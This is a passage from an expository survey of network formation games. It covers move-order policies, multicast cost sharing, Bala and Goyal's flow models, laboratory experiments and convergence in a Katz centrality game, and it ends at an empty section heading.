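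More is possible in some games where sharing a resource increases each user's delay, as traffic does on a road. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* shows that if delays are polynomials of bounded degree, a suitably chosen and fairly short sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium with constant α. For linear delays, α is barely above 2. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium* recounts Skopalik and Vöcking's proof that with arbitrary increasing delays, computing even an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete.

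### Choosing who moves next

Even when play ends quickly, the move policy can determine which equilibrium the players reach. Feldman and colleagues propose a measure of how inefficient a move policy, which they call a deviator rule, is when every selected player makes a best response. For each starting network, they divide the cost of the worst equilibrium the policy can lead to by the cost of the best one that any order of best responses could reach. The policy's inefficiency is the largest of these ratios.

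This ratio is at least 1 and at most the price of anarchy. Unlike the price of anarchy, it depends on the starting network. If play starts at an equilibrium, even a costly one, no order of moves can improve it, so every policy has a ratio of 1.

Feldman and colleagues are especially interested in local policies, which choose the next player to move using only each player's current cost, the full price of its current path, and the same two figures after its best response. If a local policy picks a player with one set of figures over a player with another, it can never reverse that choice, even in a different game. Two local policies are Max-Cost, which picks the player with the highest current cost, and Min-Path, which picks the player whose best-response path has the lowest full price.

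Max-Cost and Min-Path can lead to very different results. Suppose ten players share a start and a destination joined by three parallel edges, with costs 10, 9.5 and 1. One player uses the first edge, nine use the second, and the third is empty. Max-Cost selects the player on the first edge, whose cost is 10. Joining the nine would reduce that player's cost to 0.95, while using the third edge alone would reduce it to 1, so the player joins the nine and play ends at a total cost of 9.5. Min-Path instead selects one of the nine, who lowers their cost from about 1.06 to 1 by moving to the third edge. The other players follow, and the total cost falls to 1.

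When all players share both endpoints, Min-Path always reaches the best equilibrium available. After the first player moves to a new path, anyone who moves later will choose the same path. Suppose a later player preferred another path. Joining the first mover's path would cost that player less than the first mover had been paying there, so the other path must cost even less. The first mover would then gain by taking it too, which contradicts its having chosen a best response. The first move therefore determines the equilibrium, and Min-Path makes it the cheapest one possible. Each player moves at most once, so play ends within *n* moves for *n* players under any move policy.

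Min-Path does worse when players travel different distances. Suppose players use different stretches of a chain of segments, each consisting of parallel edges between two points. The first player to move through a segment determines which edge later movers will choose there. Each player still moves at most once, but Min-Path tends to select players with short journeys, because their paths have a low total cost even if they include needlessly expensive edges. In one example with ten players and ten segments, Min-Path leads to a total cost of about 46, compared with about 10 if the player with the longest journey moves first.

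The table gives the bounds that Feldman and colleagues prove, where *n* is the number of players and *m* is the number of segments in a chain. All rows except the first omit constant factors.

| Network | Inefficiency | Finding a better order |
|---|---|---|
| Shared start and destination | Min-Path: 1; Max-Cost: *n* | Min-Path is already optimal |
| Chain with a shared start | Min-Path: *m* | An algorithm finds the best order in *nm* steps |
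| Chain with different starts | Min-Path: 2ᵐ | *nm*² steps, if no player both starts before and ends after another |
| Extension-parallel network with a shared start | Every local policy: at least *n* | No local policy can do better |
| Any network | Up to *n* | Beating *n* is NP-hard |

The algorithms for chains use the whole network, so they are not local. When the players share a starting point, the algorithm works backwards from the far end. For each final part of the chain, it finds which player should move first, given the best continuation for the segments beyond that player's destination.

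Feldman and colleagues show that every local policy can fail on extension-parallel networks, which are built by joining networks in parallel or adding single edges in series. They construct two games with the same two kinds of player. The first kind has a cost of 22 that would fall to 10 after moving, and the second has a cost of 15 that would fall to 13. In the first game, which has 104 players, the total cost ends at 794 if a player of the first kind moves first and at 34 if a player of the second kind does. In the second game, the total ends at 30 if the first kind moves first and at 684 if the second kind does. Because the players' individual costs are the same in both games, a local policy must make the same choice in both, so it does badly in one of them.

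In general networks, finding a good order can be as hard as dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-hard problem. In Feldman and colleagues' construction, *n* players will leave an expensive edge only after a certain player opens a cheaper one. That player does so only if the small players who moved earlier are using edges whose prices add up to exactly half the available amount. Whoever sets the order must therefore find small players whose edge prices add up to that half.

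Even on parallel edges, if players have unequal weights and pay in proportion to them, every local policy has an inefficiency of at least order √n, and finding a sequence of moves with inefficiency of 3/2 or less is NP-hard. On a chain of two segments, Min-Path can be worse than optimal by a factor of order *n*, even when all weights are almost equal.

### Players who arrive one by one

The bad equilibria in these examples depend partly on starting networks that players might never have built themselves. *Best Response Dynamics in Simultaneous and Sequential Network Design Games* (Radoja, 2017) compares two more natural starting points, an empty network and a cheapest one, with and without limits on how many players can use an edge. It also examines how much selfish updates, starting from a cheapest network, can raise the highest cost any player pays.

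Chekuri, Chuzhoy and colleagues (2006) study a multicast game in which every player must connect to the same root. Players arrive one at a time, and each takes the path that is cheapest for it at that point. Once everyone has arrived, players revise their paths in any order until they reach an equilibrium. The worst case for parallel edges cannot occur here, because the first player pays the full cost of its edge and so takes the cheap one, and the others follow.

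For undirected graphs, Chekuri and colleagues proved that the final equilibrium costs at most about √n log² n times the cheapest network that connects all the players. Charikar, Karloff and colleagues, in *Online Multicast with Egalitarian Cost Sharing*, reduced this to the order of log³ n. Their proof starts from an option open to every new arrival *j*, who can buy the shortest route to an earlier arrival *i* and then follow *i*'s path to the root. This gives

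s(j) ≤ d(i, j) + s(i) − b(i)/2,

where *s* is what a player pays on arrival, d(i, j) is the price of the shortest route between the two players, and b(i) is the full price of the edges that *i* was the first to use. The last term appears because *j* pays at most half the price of those edges. If *i* opened many new edges, its neighbours can therefore connect cheaply.

The payments on arrival also add up to at most H(n) times the cost of the network. Charikar and colleagues combine this with the inequality for well-chosen pairs of players to show that the network costs at most order log² n times the optimum when the last player has arrived. Φ is at most H(n) times the network's cost, so it is at most order log³ n times the optimum, and later revisions can only lower it. They also construct cases where the final cost is of order log n times the optimum.

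The bound for the arrival phase requires a common root. Suppose instead that there is one player for each pair of vertices in a complete graph, where every edge has a price of almost exactly 1. If the players arrive in decreasing order of the price of their direct edge, each finds it slightly cheaper to buy that edge than to share two edges already bought. With 20 vertices, they buy all 190 edges, although 19 would connect everyone.

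The cost is harder to bound if some players revise before others have arrived. For players who arrive in random order, Charikar and colleagues prove a bound of √*n* times a power of log *n*, even if an adversary chooses who revises and when. They conjecture that a power of log *n* alone is enough for any order of arrival.

Chawla, Naor and colleagues (2016), in *Timing Matters*, show that departures can cause much larger losses. They study the broadcast game, in which each vertex has a player who may arrive or leave, and compare the final cost with that of the cheapest tree connecting all the vertices. In their construction, temporary players arrive along an expensive route and make it cheap to share, a group of permanent players joins, and the temporary players leave. Repeating this produces several groups close to one another, each with its own route to the root and enough members to keep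 each member's share of the cost low. No player gains by switching routes, but the equilibrium costs at least on the order of n^(1/3) times as much as the cheapest tree. The construction relies on departures, so it does not refute the conjecture by Charikar and colleagues.

### Choosing the move as well as the mover

Chawla and colleagues avoid this loss by letting a controller restore equilibrium after each batch of arrivals or departures, before the next begins. The final cost is then at most order log *n* times that of the cheapest tree.

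The proof divides the graph into small regions at many different scales. It assigns each edge of the players' tree to a region that contains the end farther from the root and is at most about a quarter as wide as the edge is long. If each region receives at most one edge, the tree satisfies the log *n* bound. If two vertices in the same region both have long edges leading towards the root, players at one can save by connecting through the other, because the new link is short and the two groups then share one long edge. The controller uses such moves to leave only one of the two edges in the region, and every player whose path ran through the relocated vertex follows.

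The controller in the broadcast game has more power than a move policy. Under Min-Path or Max-Cost, the policy selects a player, who then chooses a best response. The controller also selects the player's new path, and often sends the player to the nearest vertex that offers any saving, even if another path would save more. Every move must still benefit the player who makes it. The log *n* bound does not apply to a controller who can only choose who moves next.

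## Random revision in games where one player can form a link

The convergence proofs so far use a potential function, but the flow models have no exact potential with three or more players. Bala and Goyal proved convergence for these models with a different argument. In their process, the players who revise are chosen at random, and a player with several best responses picks one of them at random. From any network, some sequence of these moves leads to a strict Nash network, so play eventually reaches one.

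### Payoffs and the revision rule

Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Self-Organization in Communication Networks*, study the one-way flow model, in which only the player who pays for a link benefits from it. Someone who consults a web page learns what is on it, for example, while the page's author learns nothing from the reader. A player who links to *j* gains access to *j*'s information and to everything *j* obtains through its own links. The payoff is

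Uᵢ(g) = V × Rᵢ(g) − c × Lᵢ(g),

where *V* is the value of one player's information, Rᵢ is the number of players *i* can reach, including itself, *c* is the price of a link, and Lᵢ is the number of links *i* buys. The formula is the same in the two-way flow model, which Bala and Goyal analysed in their 2000 paper, but there Rᵢ counts everyone connected to *i* by links in either direction.

In each period, every player revises with some fixed probability between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A player who does not revise keeps its old links, which Bala and Goyal call inertia. A player who does revise chooses a best response to the previous period's network. If there are several best responses, it picks each with positive probability. Several players may therefore revise in the same period without seeing one another's changes.

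Inertia stops players from cycling forever. Bala and Goyal describe a four-player cycle that arises when everyone revises in every period. One such cycle, with *V* > *c*, begins when player 1 links to players 2 and 3, player 2 links to player 4, and players 3 and 4 both link to player 2. Nobody links to player 1, so the other three players all link to player 1 in the next period. At the same time, players 1, 3 and 4 drop their links to player 2, because each could reach player 2 through somebody else's link. Now three players link to player 1 and nobody links to player 2, so by the same reasoning the players return to the first network. Each player has only one best response in every period, so random tie-breaking cannot end the cycle. Inertia can end it because some players eventually keep their links while others revise.

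### How a wheel forms

If *V* > *c*, a one-way network is a Nash equilibrium exactly when everyone can reach everyone else and no link is superfluous. Bala and Goyal count 5 such networks for three players, 58 for four, 1,069 for five and more than 20,000 for six. Only the wheel is a strict equilibrium. It also gives the players the highest combined payoff, since *n* players need at least *n* links to reach one another and only the wheel has exactly *n*.

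Four players can build a wheel from the empty network in five periods. In this example, *V* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, and only one player revises in each period.

| Period | Player who revises | Best response | Payoff before | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Link to 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | Link to 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | Link to 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3 | Link to 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | Keep only the link to 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

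After the first period, player 4 reaches everyone, so player 1 needs only a link to player 4. Player 1 then reaches everyone too, and player 2 can link to player 1. By the last period, player 3 reaches players 1 and 2, so player 4 can cut two of its three links.

Bala and Goyal's proof follows the same plan from any starting network. They pick a player and let it make a best response, after which it reaches everybody. The others then revise in order, starting with players who have no links except perhaps to the chosen player. The first links to the chosen player, and each later one links to the player who moved before it. Finally, the chosen player cuts every link except one to the last mover. The full proof is longer because the starting network may contain groups whose members already reach one another, and these groups must first form a chain.

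A wheel is absorbing, meaning that it is permanent once formed, because every player's only best response is to keep its link. Every network can reach a wheel through a chain of moves that has positive probability, so play ends at a wheel with probability one. Play in a weakly acyclic game likewise ends at an equilibrium, but here some moves in the chain may leave the mover's payoff unchanged. If players always kept their links when indifferent, any of the 58 four-player equilibria could be permanent.

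A particular chain can be very unlikely. If each player in the example revises half the time and splits ties evenly, the chance of exactly those five moves, while no one else changes links, is about 1 in 6.3 million. Play usually reaches a wheel by one of many other routes. Bala and Goyal ran 2,000 simulations from random starting networks for each setting. With seven players there are more than four trillion networks, yet play reached a wheel in fewer than 40 periods on average when each player revised with probability 0.4. With more than three players, reaching a wheel took longer when that probability was close to 0, because little changed from one period to the next, or close to 1, because too many players moved at once.

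### How a star forms

In the two-way flow model with *V* > *c*, play ends at a centre-sponsored star, in which the central player pays for a link to each of the others. Play can reach this star from the empty network in two periods. In the first, every player revises and links to everyone else. In the second, everyone except player 1 revises, and each cuts all its own links because the others' links already connect it to the whole group. Only player 1's links remain, and they form the star.

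The star can also form from a network that is already an equilibrium. In a periphery-sponsored star, each outer player pays for its own link to the centre. This equilibrium is not strict, because an outer player could redirect its link to another outer player at no loss. Four periods can turn it into a centre-sponsored star:

1. All the outer players revise, and each redirects its link to the next outer player. They now form a ring, and the centre has lost all its connections.
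2. The centre revises and buys a link to one member of the ring.
3. All the outer players revise. Each could reach everyone without its own link, so they all cut their links at the same time.
4. The centre has one link left. It revises and buys a link to every other player.

This route works only because several players revise at once. In a two-way equilibrium with *V* > *c*, every link is the only connection between two parts of the network. A player who revises alone must therefore form as many links as it owned before to stay connected to everyone, though it may choose different targets. If players took turns, the number of links each one owned would never change, so a periphery-sponsored star could never become a centre-sponsored one. Taking turns would thus prevent play from reaching a strict equilibrium here, although it prevents cycles in some games.

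The two stars have the same total cost and give everyone the same access, so this change moves the whole cost to the centre without any overall gain. In the one-way model, by contrast, many equilibria contain more links than the wheel, and moving to a wheel lowers the total cost.

### Expensive links, fading information and unequal costs

When a link costs more than a single player's information is worth, nobody wants to link to an isolated player, and the empty network becomes a strict equilibrium. Play in the one-way model can then end at the empty network instead of a wheel. If *c* is above (n − 1)*V*, the empty network is the only possible outcome.

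At intermediate costs, chance can determine whether the network becomes a wheel or empty. Suppose three players start from a star in which player 1 links to players 2 and 3 and both link back, and *c* is between *V* and 2*V*. If player 2 revises first, it may redirect its link to player 3, which gives it the same access. Player 1 can then reach player 3 through player 2, so it cuts its link to player 3, leaving a wheel. If player 1 revises first, it cuts both links, because each gives access to only one person. Player 3 then redirects its link to player 2, who still links to player 1. Next, player 2 cuts its link, which now reaches only player 1. Player 3's link then reaches only player 2, so player 3 cuts it too, leaving the network empty.

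In Bala and Goyal's simulations at these costs, play ended in the empty network only once or twice in 2,000 runs with four players, and never with five, six or seven. Play converged faster than at lower link costs, apparently because players had fewer equally good choices.

Play may never settle if information loses value with each link it travels. Let information from a player *k* links away be worth δᵏV, where δ is between 0 and 1. In a wheel of four, each player is three links away from one of the others. A direct link to that player would add (δ − δ³)V, so if *c* is lower than this, everyone wants a second link and the wheel is no longer an equilibrium. When *c* is also above (δ − δ²)V, Bala and Goyal found starting networks from which the four players may keep trying to form a wheel without ever staying in one.

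Simulations covered more than 2,000 combinations of cost and decay for each group size from three to nine players. Play settled for all combinations with three players, 92.6% with four and 76.2% with nine. The final networks often consisted of several small wheels connected to one another. In *Essays on Network Formation*, Zeng studies a sharper limit on the flow of information, where players benefit only from others at a distance of two. Many networks with a core and a periphery are then strict equilibria.

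In the two-way model, decay can determine who pays for the links in a star. *Core and periphery in networks* (Hojman and Szeidl, 2008) combines decay with decreasing returns, so each additional connection is worth less than the one before. The only equilibrium in its model is a periphery-sponsored star, in which the centre buys no links and earns more than anyone else.

*Local Dynamics in Network Formation* (Derks, Kuipers and colleagues, 2008) reviews results for the one-way model in which players value one another's information differently. A Nash equilibrium exists if all of a player's links cost the same, even if that cost varies between players. If the cost also depends on whom the player links to, there may be no Nash equilibrium, however small the differences in cost, and play then cannot settle under any revision rule.

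### Changing one link per turn

Players in Bala and Goyal's model can replace all their links at once, and finding the best replacement may be difficult. It is easy when everyone's information has the same value and a link costs less than that value, because a player can just buy enough links to reach everyone and no more. Derks and colleagues prove that finding a best response is NP-hard when values differ, even if all links have the same price.

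Their proof encodes the set cover problem, the task of covering a list of items with as few of the available collections as possible. Suppose there are five items and four collections, all represented by players, and each collection links to the items it contains. Another player, the hub, links to all five items. The player choosing links values each item at 1, each collection at 7/8 and the hub at 0, and pays 1 per link. A link to the hub yields 5 − 1 = 4. A link to a collection costs 1/8 more than the collection itself is worth, so two collections that cover all five items yield 5 − 2/8 = 4.75, and three yield 4.625. Any choice of collections that misses an item yields less than 4. The best response is therefore to link to the smallest set of collections that covers every item.

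Derks and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing only one change per turn. A randomly chosen player may add a link, delete one, replace one, or pass. There are at most n² such moves, so the player can check them all. A wheel can still form quickly. In their example, three players start from the empty network, with each player's information worth 2 and each link costing 1. Player 1 links to player 3, player 3 links to player 1, and player 2 links to player 3. Player 1 then redirects its link to player 2, which completes the wheel.

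As in Kawald and Lenzner's one-link version of network creation, play may stop at a network that is not a full equilibrium. Derks and colleagues identify payoffs for which this cannot happen in a certain type of network. It is enough that:

- payoffs from parts of the network that meet only at one player add up for that player;
- a player never gains by linking to somebody it already reaches;
- if *j* already reaches *k*, a link to *j* is at least as good as a link to *k*.

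The result applies to networks in which no player receives more than one link. In such a network, a player needs at most one link to each separate part of the network, so if it could gain by changing several links, it could also gain by changing one. The result can fail without the third condition. In one counterexample, a player gets a positive payoff only if it links to exactly those players who have no links of their own. Changing any single link doesn't raise the player's payoff, but changing all its links at once raises it from 0 to 1.

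Two more conditions guarantee that an equilibrium exists. A worthwhile link must remain worthwhile when other links are added, and also when a shortcut between two members of a ring is removed. The proof uses networks in which every link is worthwhile and no player is the target of more than one link. Among these, it takes one that maximizes the number of players each player reaches, summed over all players. If some player could gain by a single change, another network of the same type would have a larger sum, which is a contradiction. Unlike a potential, this sum can fall during play, for instance when a player cuts a link that costs more than it brings in, so the argument does not prove convergence.

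Derks and colleagues also prove that play converges with probability one when players make random single changes that do not lower their payoffs. The final network is an equilibrium even if players may replace all their links. One-way payoffs satisfy all these conditions when all of a given player's links cost the same.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *It's all about Connections*, Falk and Kosfeld (2003) tested both flow models with groups of four people who chose their links simultaneously in each period. Every player earned 10 points for each person they reached, including themselves. A link cost 5, 15 or 25 points in the one-way treatments and 5 or 15 in the two-way treatments.

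In the one-way treatments, groups often formed the wheel, and did so more often as they gained experience. In the two-way treatments, no group formed a centre-sponsored star, which the theory predicted only when links cost 5, because the empty network is the only strict equilibrium when they cost 15. Higher link costs made equilibria more common in the one-way model and less common in the two-way model. Between 31% and 52% of networks were efficient, meaning they gave the group its highest possible total payoff.

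Falk and Kosfeld suggest two reasons why stars did not form. A star is harder to coordinate on, because the group must settle on one person to buy all the links, whereas everyone does the same thing in a wheel. A star is also unequal. At a price of 5 per link, its centre earns 25 points and the others earn 40, whereas everyone earns 35 in a wheel. Coordination cannot be the whole explanation, because groups in the two-way treatments usually abandoned an equilibrium even after reaching one, while groups in the one-way treatments almost always stayed. People were also less likely to keep their links in networks with more unequal payoffs, even after Falk and Kosfeld accounted for whether those links were a best response.

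*On the sequential formation of networks* (Charroin, 2014) describes two later experiments that made the star easier to reach. In one, Berninghaus, Ott and Vogt changed the flow of benefits so that the person who pays for a link also reaches the other person's contacts, but not the reverse. The periphery-sponsored star then becomes a strict equilibrium, and it requires each outer player to buy only one link. About half of the groups formed this star or came close to it.

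Goeree, Riedl and Ule kept the two-way flow with decay, but one group member either paid less to form links or was more valuable to reach. The same people played together for 30 rounds. When the group included a high-value member, between 40% and 50% of networks were strict equilibria, usually with that person at the centre, and stars became more common over time. Including a low-cost member had a smaller effect. In equilibrium, a low-cost centre pays for everyone's links and earns less than the others, while a high-value centre can let the others pay.

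In *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used much larger groups and let people change links at any moment. The 480 participants played in groups of 10 or 50. Each group played one practice round and five rounds for money. Rounds lasted six minutes, with a practice minute before payoffs counted. Access to a person was worth 10 points, and a link cost 20 points in the small groups and 100 in the large ones. In the two-way treatments, benefits shrank by 10% with each step.

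Choi and colleagues first simulated players who take turns making the one-link change that gives them the greatest immediate benefit. In at least 96% of runs, play ended in a wheel in the one-way model and in a periphery-sponsored star in the two-way model. Simulations that began with the networks participants had built in the practice minute always reached these outcomes. The table shows how participants did in the last 30 seconds of each round, with efficiency measured as the group's total payoff as a share of the maximum.

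| Model and group size | Average efficiency | Average share of players in the largest connected group | Share of players whose links were a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, 10 players | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| One-way, 50 players | 37% | 52% | 80% |
| Two-way, 10 players | 88% | 92% | 68% |
| Two-way, 50 players | 81% | 96% | 54% |

The large one-way groups did badly even though 80% of players were making a best response. A wheel depends on every link. If one player in a wheel of 50 cuts their link, players reach an average of 25.5 people, including themselves, instead of 50. If an outer player in a periphery-sponsored star cuts their link, only that player loses access to the rest.

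The mistakes in the large one-way groups also followed a pattern. Choi and colleagues fitted a model in which people sometimes make a best response, sometimes choose at random and sometimes link to whoever has the most links. The last rule accounted for about 20% of decisions in these groups, but less than 4% in the other three treatments. It is usually a poor rule in the one-way model because the benefit of linking to someone depends on how many people they reach. A person with many links may reach no more than a person with one.

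In the large two-way groups, a few people departed from myopic play by buying many links early in the round, apparently to become the centre, and cutting them once others had linked to them. As a result, the network came to resemble a star, but the future centres spent too much on links. Over the round, the most connected player averaged about −60 points, while a player who bought no links would have earned at least 10.

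## Convergence by rising payoffs in the Katz centrality game

In the game that Balaji and colleagues introduced in April 2026, an improving move by one player never lowers another player's payoff. Payoffs therefore never fall, and because they are bounded, they converge. This convergence does not depend on chance, whereas Bala and Goyal's processes converge because random moves eventually follow a path to a network that no player changes.

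### Dividing a budget of influence

A fixed graph determines which players each player *i* can link to, called its neighbours. Player *i* has a budget Bᵢ between 0 and 1, which may stand for time or money, and divides it among its neighbours. The weight wᵢⱼ that *i* puts on its link to *j* measures how strongly *i* directly influences *j*. Players may leave part of their budget unused, and the graph may let a player link to itself.

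A player's payoff is its Katz centrality cᵢ, a measure of total influence named after Leo Katz, who proposed it in 1953. To compute it, take every walk through the network that starts at *i*, multiply the weights along the walk, and add up the products. A walk may visit the same player several times. Because every budget is below 1, long walks count for little and the sum is finite. (Larger budgets are possible if each further step is discounted enough, which amounts to scaling all the budgets down.)

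Every walk from *i* begins with a step to some neighbour *j*, where it either stops or continues as a walk from *j*. Hence

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (1 + cⱼ).

Influence over an influential neighbour is thus worth more than influence over an isolated one.

### Why nobody loses

To see how a move by player *i* affects another player *j*, separate the walks that start at *j* into those that reach *i* and those that never do. Let pⱼ be the total weight of the walks that never reach *i*, and qⱼ the total weight of the walks that stop the first time they reach *i*. Then

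cⱼ = pⱼ + qⱼ (1 + cᵢ).

None of the walks in pⱼ or qⱼ uses a link out of *i*, so both numbers stay fixed when *i* revises. If the revision raises cᵢ, then cⱼ rises too, or stays the same if *j* has no route to *i*.

The same separation shows what a best response looks like. Substituting this expression for each cⱼ into the formula for cᵢ gives

cᵢ = Σⱼ dⱼwᵢⱼ / (1 − Σⱼ qⱼwᵢⱼ), where dⱼ = 1 + pⱼ + qⱼ,

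and dⱼ = qⱼ = 1 for a link from *i* to itself. A player who puts its whole budget on *j* gets Bᵢdⱼ/(1 − Bᵢqⱼ). Let *M* be the highest of these values over all neighbours, so that dⱼ ≤ M(1/Bᵢ − qⱼ) for each of them. Multiply this inequality by wᵢⱼ and add over the neighbours. Since the weights sum to at most Bᵢ, the numerator of cᵢ is at most *M* times the denominator. No division of the budget can therefore pay more than *M*, and some best response puts everything on one neighbour.

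A player's change of weights is an improvement exactly when it raises Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(1 + cⱼ) with every cⱼ held at its present value, so the player can recognise an improving move from the current centralities alone. Finding the best move is harder, because the move may also raise the target's centrality. Balaji and colleagues show that a best response always uses the whole budget, and only on the neighbours who are most central after the move.

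### One centrality for each player

It follows that a network is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's centrality equals

vᵢ(c) = Bᵢ (1 + the highest centrality among *i*'s neighbours).

A player with less than this could gain by shifting budget to its most central neighbour.

If two lists of centralities differ by at most *g* for any player, the highest centralities among *i*'s neighbours also differ by at most *g*, so the two values of vᵢ differ by at most Bᵢg. Applying *v* to both lists therefore shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor B_max, the largest budget. This makes *v* a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, c*. Each player has the same centrality in every equilibrium network, though the links may be quite different.

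At least one such network exists. If each player puts its whole budget on a neighbour with the highest value in c*, then c* is the only solution to the equations cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(1 + cⱼ) for the resulting network.

Under best-response dynamics, no centrality falls and none can exceed B_max/(1 − B_max), so each approaches a limit. Immediately after player *i* moves, cᵢ = vᵢ(c). If every player moves infinitely often, this equality must hold for all of them in the limit, so the limit is c*. The order of moves can otherwise be random, fixed or chosen by an adversary.

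The same argument shows that each player's equilibrium centrality is the highest it can have in any permitted network, so selfish play leaves no player worse off. In any permitted network, cᵢ ≤ vᵢ(c), because a player cannot do better by spreading its budget than by giving it all to a neighbour with the highest centrality. Applying *v* repeatedly never lowers these centralities, and they converge to the equilibrium centralities c*, so the original centralities cannot exceed c*.

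The sum of all centralities is an ordinal potential for the game, although Balaji and colleagues do not use one. When one player changes its weights, every other player's centrality moves in the same direction as that player's or stays the same. But because there are infinitely many possible weights, a potential doesn't guarantee that arbitrary improving moves lead to equilibrium. For example, a player with a budget of 0.5 might raise the weight on its link to itself from 0.1 to 0.15, then to 0.175, halving the distance to 0.2 each time. Every step raises its centrality, but never to 0.25, while putting the whole budget on that link would give it a centrality of 1. The convergence proof rules out such sequences by having players make best responses.

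### Three players who start with no links

Suppose three players have budgets of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, can link to anyone including themselves, and start with no links. They move in the order 3, 2, 1, 3, 2.

| Mover | Best response | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Whole budget on itself | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Whole budget on itself | 0 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Whole budget on itself | 1 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
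| 3 | Whole budget on player 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Whole budget on player 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

At the first move everyone has centrality 0, so a link to player 1 or player 2 would give player 3 only 0.2. A link to itself gives 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, because its influence then feeds back into itself. Once player 1 has a centrality of 1, a link to player 1 gives player 3 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and player 2 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. After both have made that link, nobody can improve. If the players had moved in the order 1, 2, 3, they would have reached the same network in three moves.

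In this run, each move changes only the mover's centrality. If player 3 had started with its budget on player 2, player 2's first move would also have raised player 3's centrality from 0.2 to 0.333.

The final values agree with a formula that Balaji and colleagues prove for the case where all links are allowed, including links to oneself:

cᵢ = Bᵢ/(1 − B_max).

Here 1 − B_max is 0.5, so the centralities are twice the budgets. In equilibrium, every player spends its whole budget on players with the largest budget. If only one player has the largest budget, the network is a star around that player.

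When the graph rules out some links, a player's centrality depends on its position as well as its budget. In a simulation with ten players, Balaji and colleagues gave three of them the same budget of about 0.17. Two ended with a centrality of 1.51 and the third with 0.62. The first two could link to players with a centrality of 7.82, while the most central neighbour available to the third had 2.64. If every player may link to itself, equilibrium networks are also hierarchical, in that no player links to anyone less central than itself, and players who can all reach one another have equal budgets and equal centralities.

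### What the theorem leaves open

The centralities converge, but the links can keep changing when a player has more than one best response. If player 2's budget in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.4, player 3 would get a payoff of 0.4 however it divided its budget between players 1 and 2, and every such division would give an equilibrium.

Balaji and colleagues also state, without proof, that play ends at an equilibrium after finitely many moves if only players who can improve get a turn and each puts its whole budget on a single neighbour. The proof is short. At any time each of the *n* players has either its starting weights or its whole budget on one of at most *n* neighbours, so there are at most (n + 1)ⁿ possible networks. The sum of centralities rises with every move, so no network can recur. This bound on the length of play is of little use, since ten players already allow about 26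 billion networks.

The results imply a rate of convergence, although none is stated. Let *g* be the largest amount by which any player falls short of its equilibrium centrality. When player *i* moves, its centrality becomes vᵢ evaluated at the new centralities. These are no lower than the old ones, so the player's shortfall is now at most Bᵢg, and later moves cannot increase it. After a round in which everyone moves, the largest shortfall is therefore at most B_max × g, where B_max is the largest budget. If B_max is 0.89, about the level in the ten-player simulation, 40 rounds reduce the largest shortfall at least a hundredfold.

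This rate also implies that ordinary best-response dynamics reach the equilibrium centralities in finitely many rounds, even if players divide their budgets between equally good neighbours. Eventually the largest shortfall is smaller than the smallest gap in equilibrium centrality between any player's best and next-best neighbours. From then on, every best response uses only the neighbours that are best in equilibrium, and after one more round all players have exactly their equilibrium centralities. But the gap may be tiny, so the number of rounds can still be large when the top budget is close to 1.

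A slightly different rule has a bound that does not depend on the budgets. The equation cᵢ = vᵢ(c) also describes a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning in which a decision-maker moves between states and collects rewards. Here the states are the players, and choosing neighbour *j* in state *i* yields a reward of Bᵢ, leads to state *j* and multiplies all later rewards by the discount factor Bᵢ. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, study a method that changes one choice at a time, always making the change with the highest immediate gain. They prove that it finds the optimum within the order of n⁵m³ log² n changes, where *m* is the number of available choices, even if every choice has its own discount factor.

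In the Katz game, this method would have the player with the most to gain at current centralities move next, shifting its whole budget to its most central neighbour. With all links allowed, *m* is n² and the bound grows like n¹¹ log² n, which is far too large to be a practical forecast but grows more slowly than the number of networks, which is exponential. Each move raises the player's payoff but is not always a best response, because the rule does not account for how the move changes the target's own centrality. The bound therefore does not apply to best-response dynamics.

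### A price on links

In the Katz game an unspent budget is worth nothing, so players never gain by cutting back, but they can if links have a price. Suppose two players have budgets of 0.5, can link only to each other, and pay 1.5 per unit of weight. If neither has a link, a player who spends the whole budget gets a centrality of 0.5 but pays 0.75, so neither adds a link. If both spend everything, each has a centrality of 1 and a net payoff of 0.25, so neither removes its link. The game now has two equilibria with different centralities, and the starting network can determine which one the players reach.

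An improving move can also harm another player. If player 1 spends 0.5 and player 2 spends 0.25, player 1 has a centrality of 0.71, less than the 0.75 it pays. So player 1 cuts its link, and player 2's centrality drops from 0.43 to 0.25.

Multiple equilibria are common in a larger model with priced links. In *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks*, Arieli, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues (2026) let players buy any number of links at a fixed price each. All links are equally strong, and each link benefits both players it connects. A player's payoff is their Katz centrality, or a similar count of walks, minus the price of the links they bought. The paper proves that every Nash equilibrium consists of a core, whose members are linked to everyone, and a periphery, whose members are linked only to the core. The core may be empty or include all players.

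The size of the core is often not unique. With ten players, a weight of 0.1 per link and a price of 0.205 per link, the conditions that Arieli and colleagues derive allow four kinds of equilibrium: no links at all, a star, a core of two, and the complete network. A player outside the core has a centrality of 0 in the empty network, 0.21 in the star and 0.49 with a core of two, while every player has 9 in the complete network. Several equilibria can exist because a link is worth more to a player who already has others, and more when it leads to a well-connected part of the network. Players who start in the empty network stay there, because even buying all nine links would cost a player more than the centrality gained.

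### Budgets without shared interests

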